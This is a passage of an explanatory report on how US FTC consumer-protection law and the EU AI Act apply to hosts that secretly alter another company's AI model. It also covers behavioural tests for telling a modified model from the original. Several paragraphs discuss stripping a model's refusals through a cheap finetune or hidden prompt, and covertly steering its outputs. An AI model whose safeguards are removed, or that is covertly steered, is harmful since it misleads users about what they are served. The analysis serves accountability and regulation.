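The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says the agency's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI could do. Zhang and colleagues compare their idea of a deceptive model claim to those concerns.

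On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that steer their models' answers. In its announcement, the agency said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the proposal more broadly, as covering undisclosed objectives in general. On that reading, it could cover a host that secretly promotes products, but it less clearly covers one that removes refusals. The announcement doesn't mention hosts or resellers that alter another company's model.

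Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) reports that companies can shape what users expect through truthful disclosures, but these must be prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing. A line in the terms of service would therefore probably not protect a host whose model page promised unmodified weights.

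The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. The FTC wouldn't have to decide which answers are true in a case about a host that promised one set of weights and served another.

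### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) interprets this to mean that a company that modifies someone else's model, such as a host, becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

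Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. A finetune on 500 examples of 500 tokens each uses 250,000 tokens, which is 20 million times less, and a hidden prompt requires no training.

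Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only its changes and any new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must also give companies that build on their models information about intended tasks and acceptable use, which is the closest these rules come to requiring an accurate description of the model. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't settle whether a false description breaks other EU laws.

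The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if the discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The one-third test isn't conclusive. The guidelines aren't legally binding, the Commission says its approach may change, and the underlying criterion is a significant change to the model, which doesn't always take much computing. Removing the refusals of a very capable model arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, even if the edit costs only a few dollars.

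*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses tests that would fit this argument better. These tests measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. One option is to compare the two versions' answers to the same questions, much as the auditor did with Larkfield's refusals. The study doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. If regulators adopted this approach, a cheap edit that removed a model's refusals could count as a new model, while an expensive finetune that barely changed its behaviour might not.
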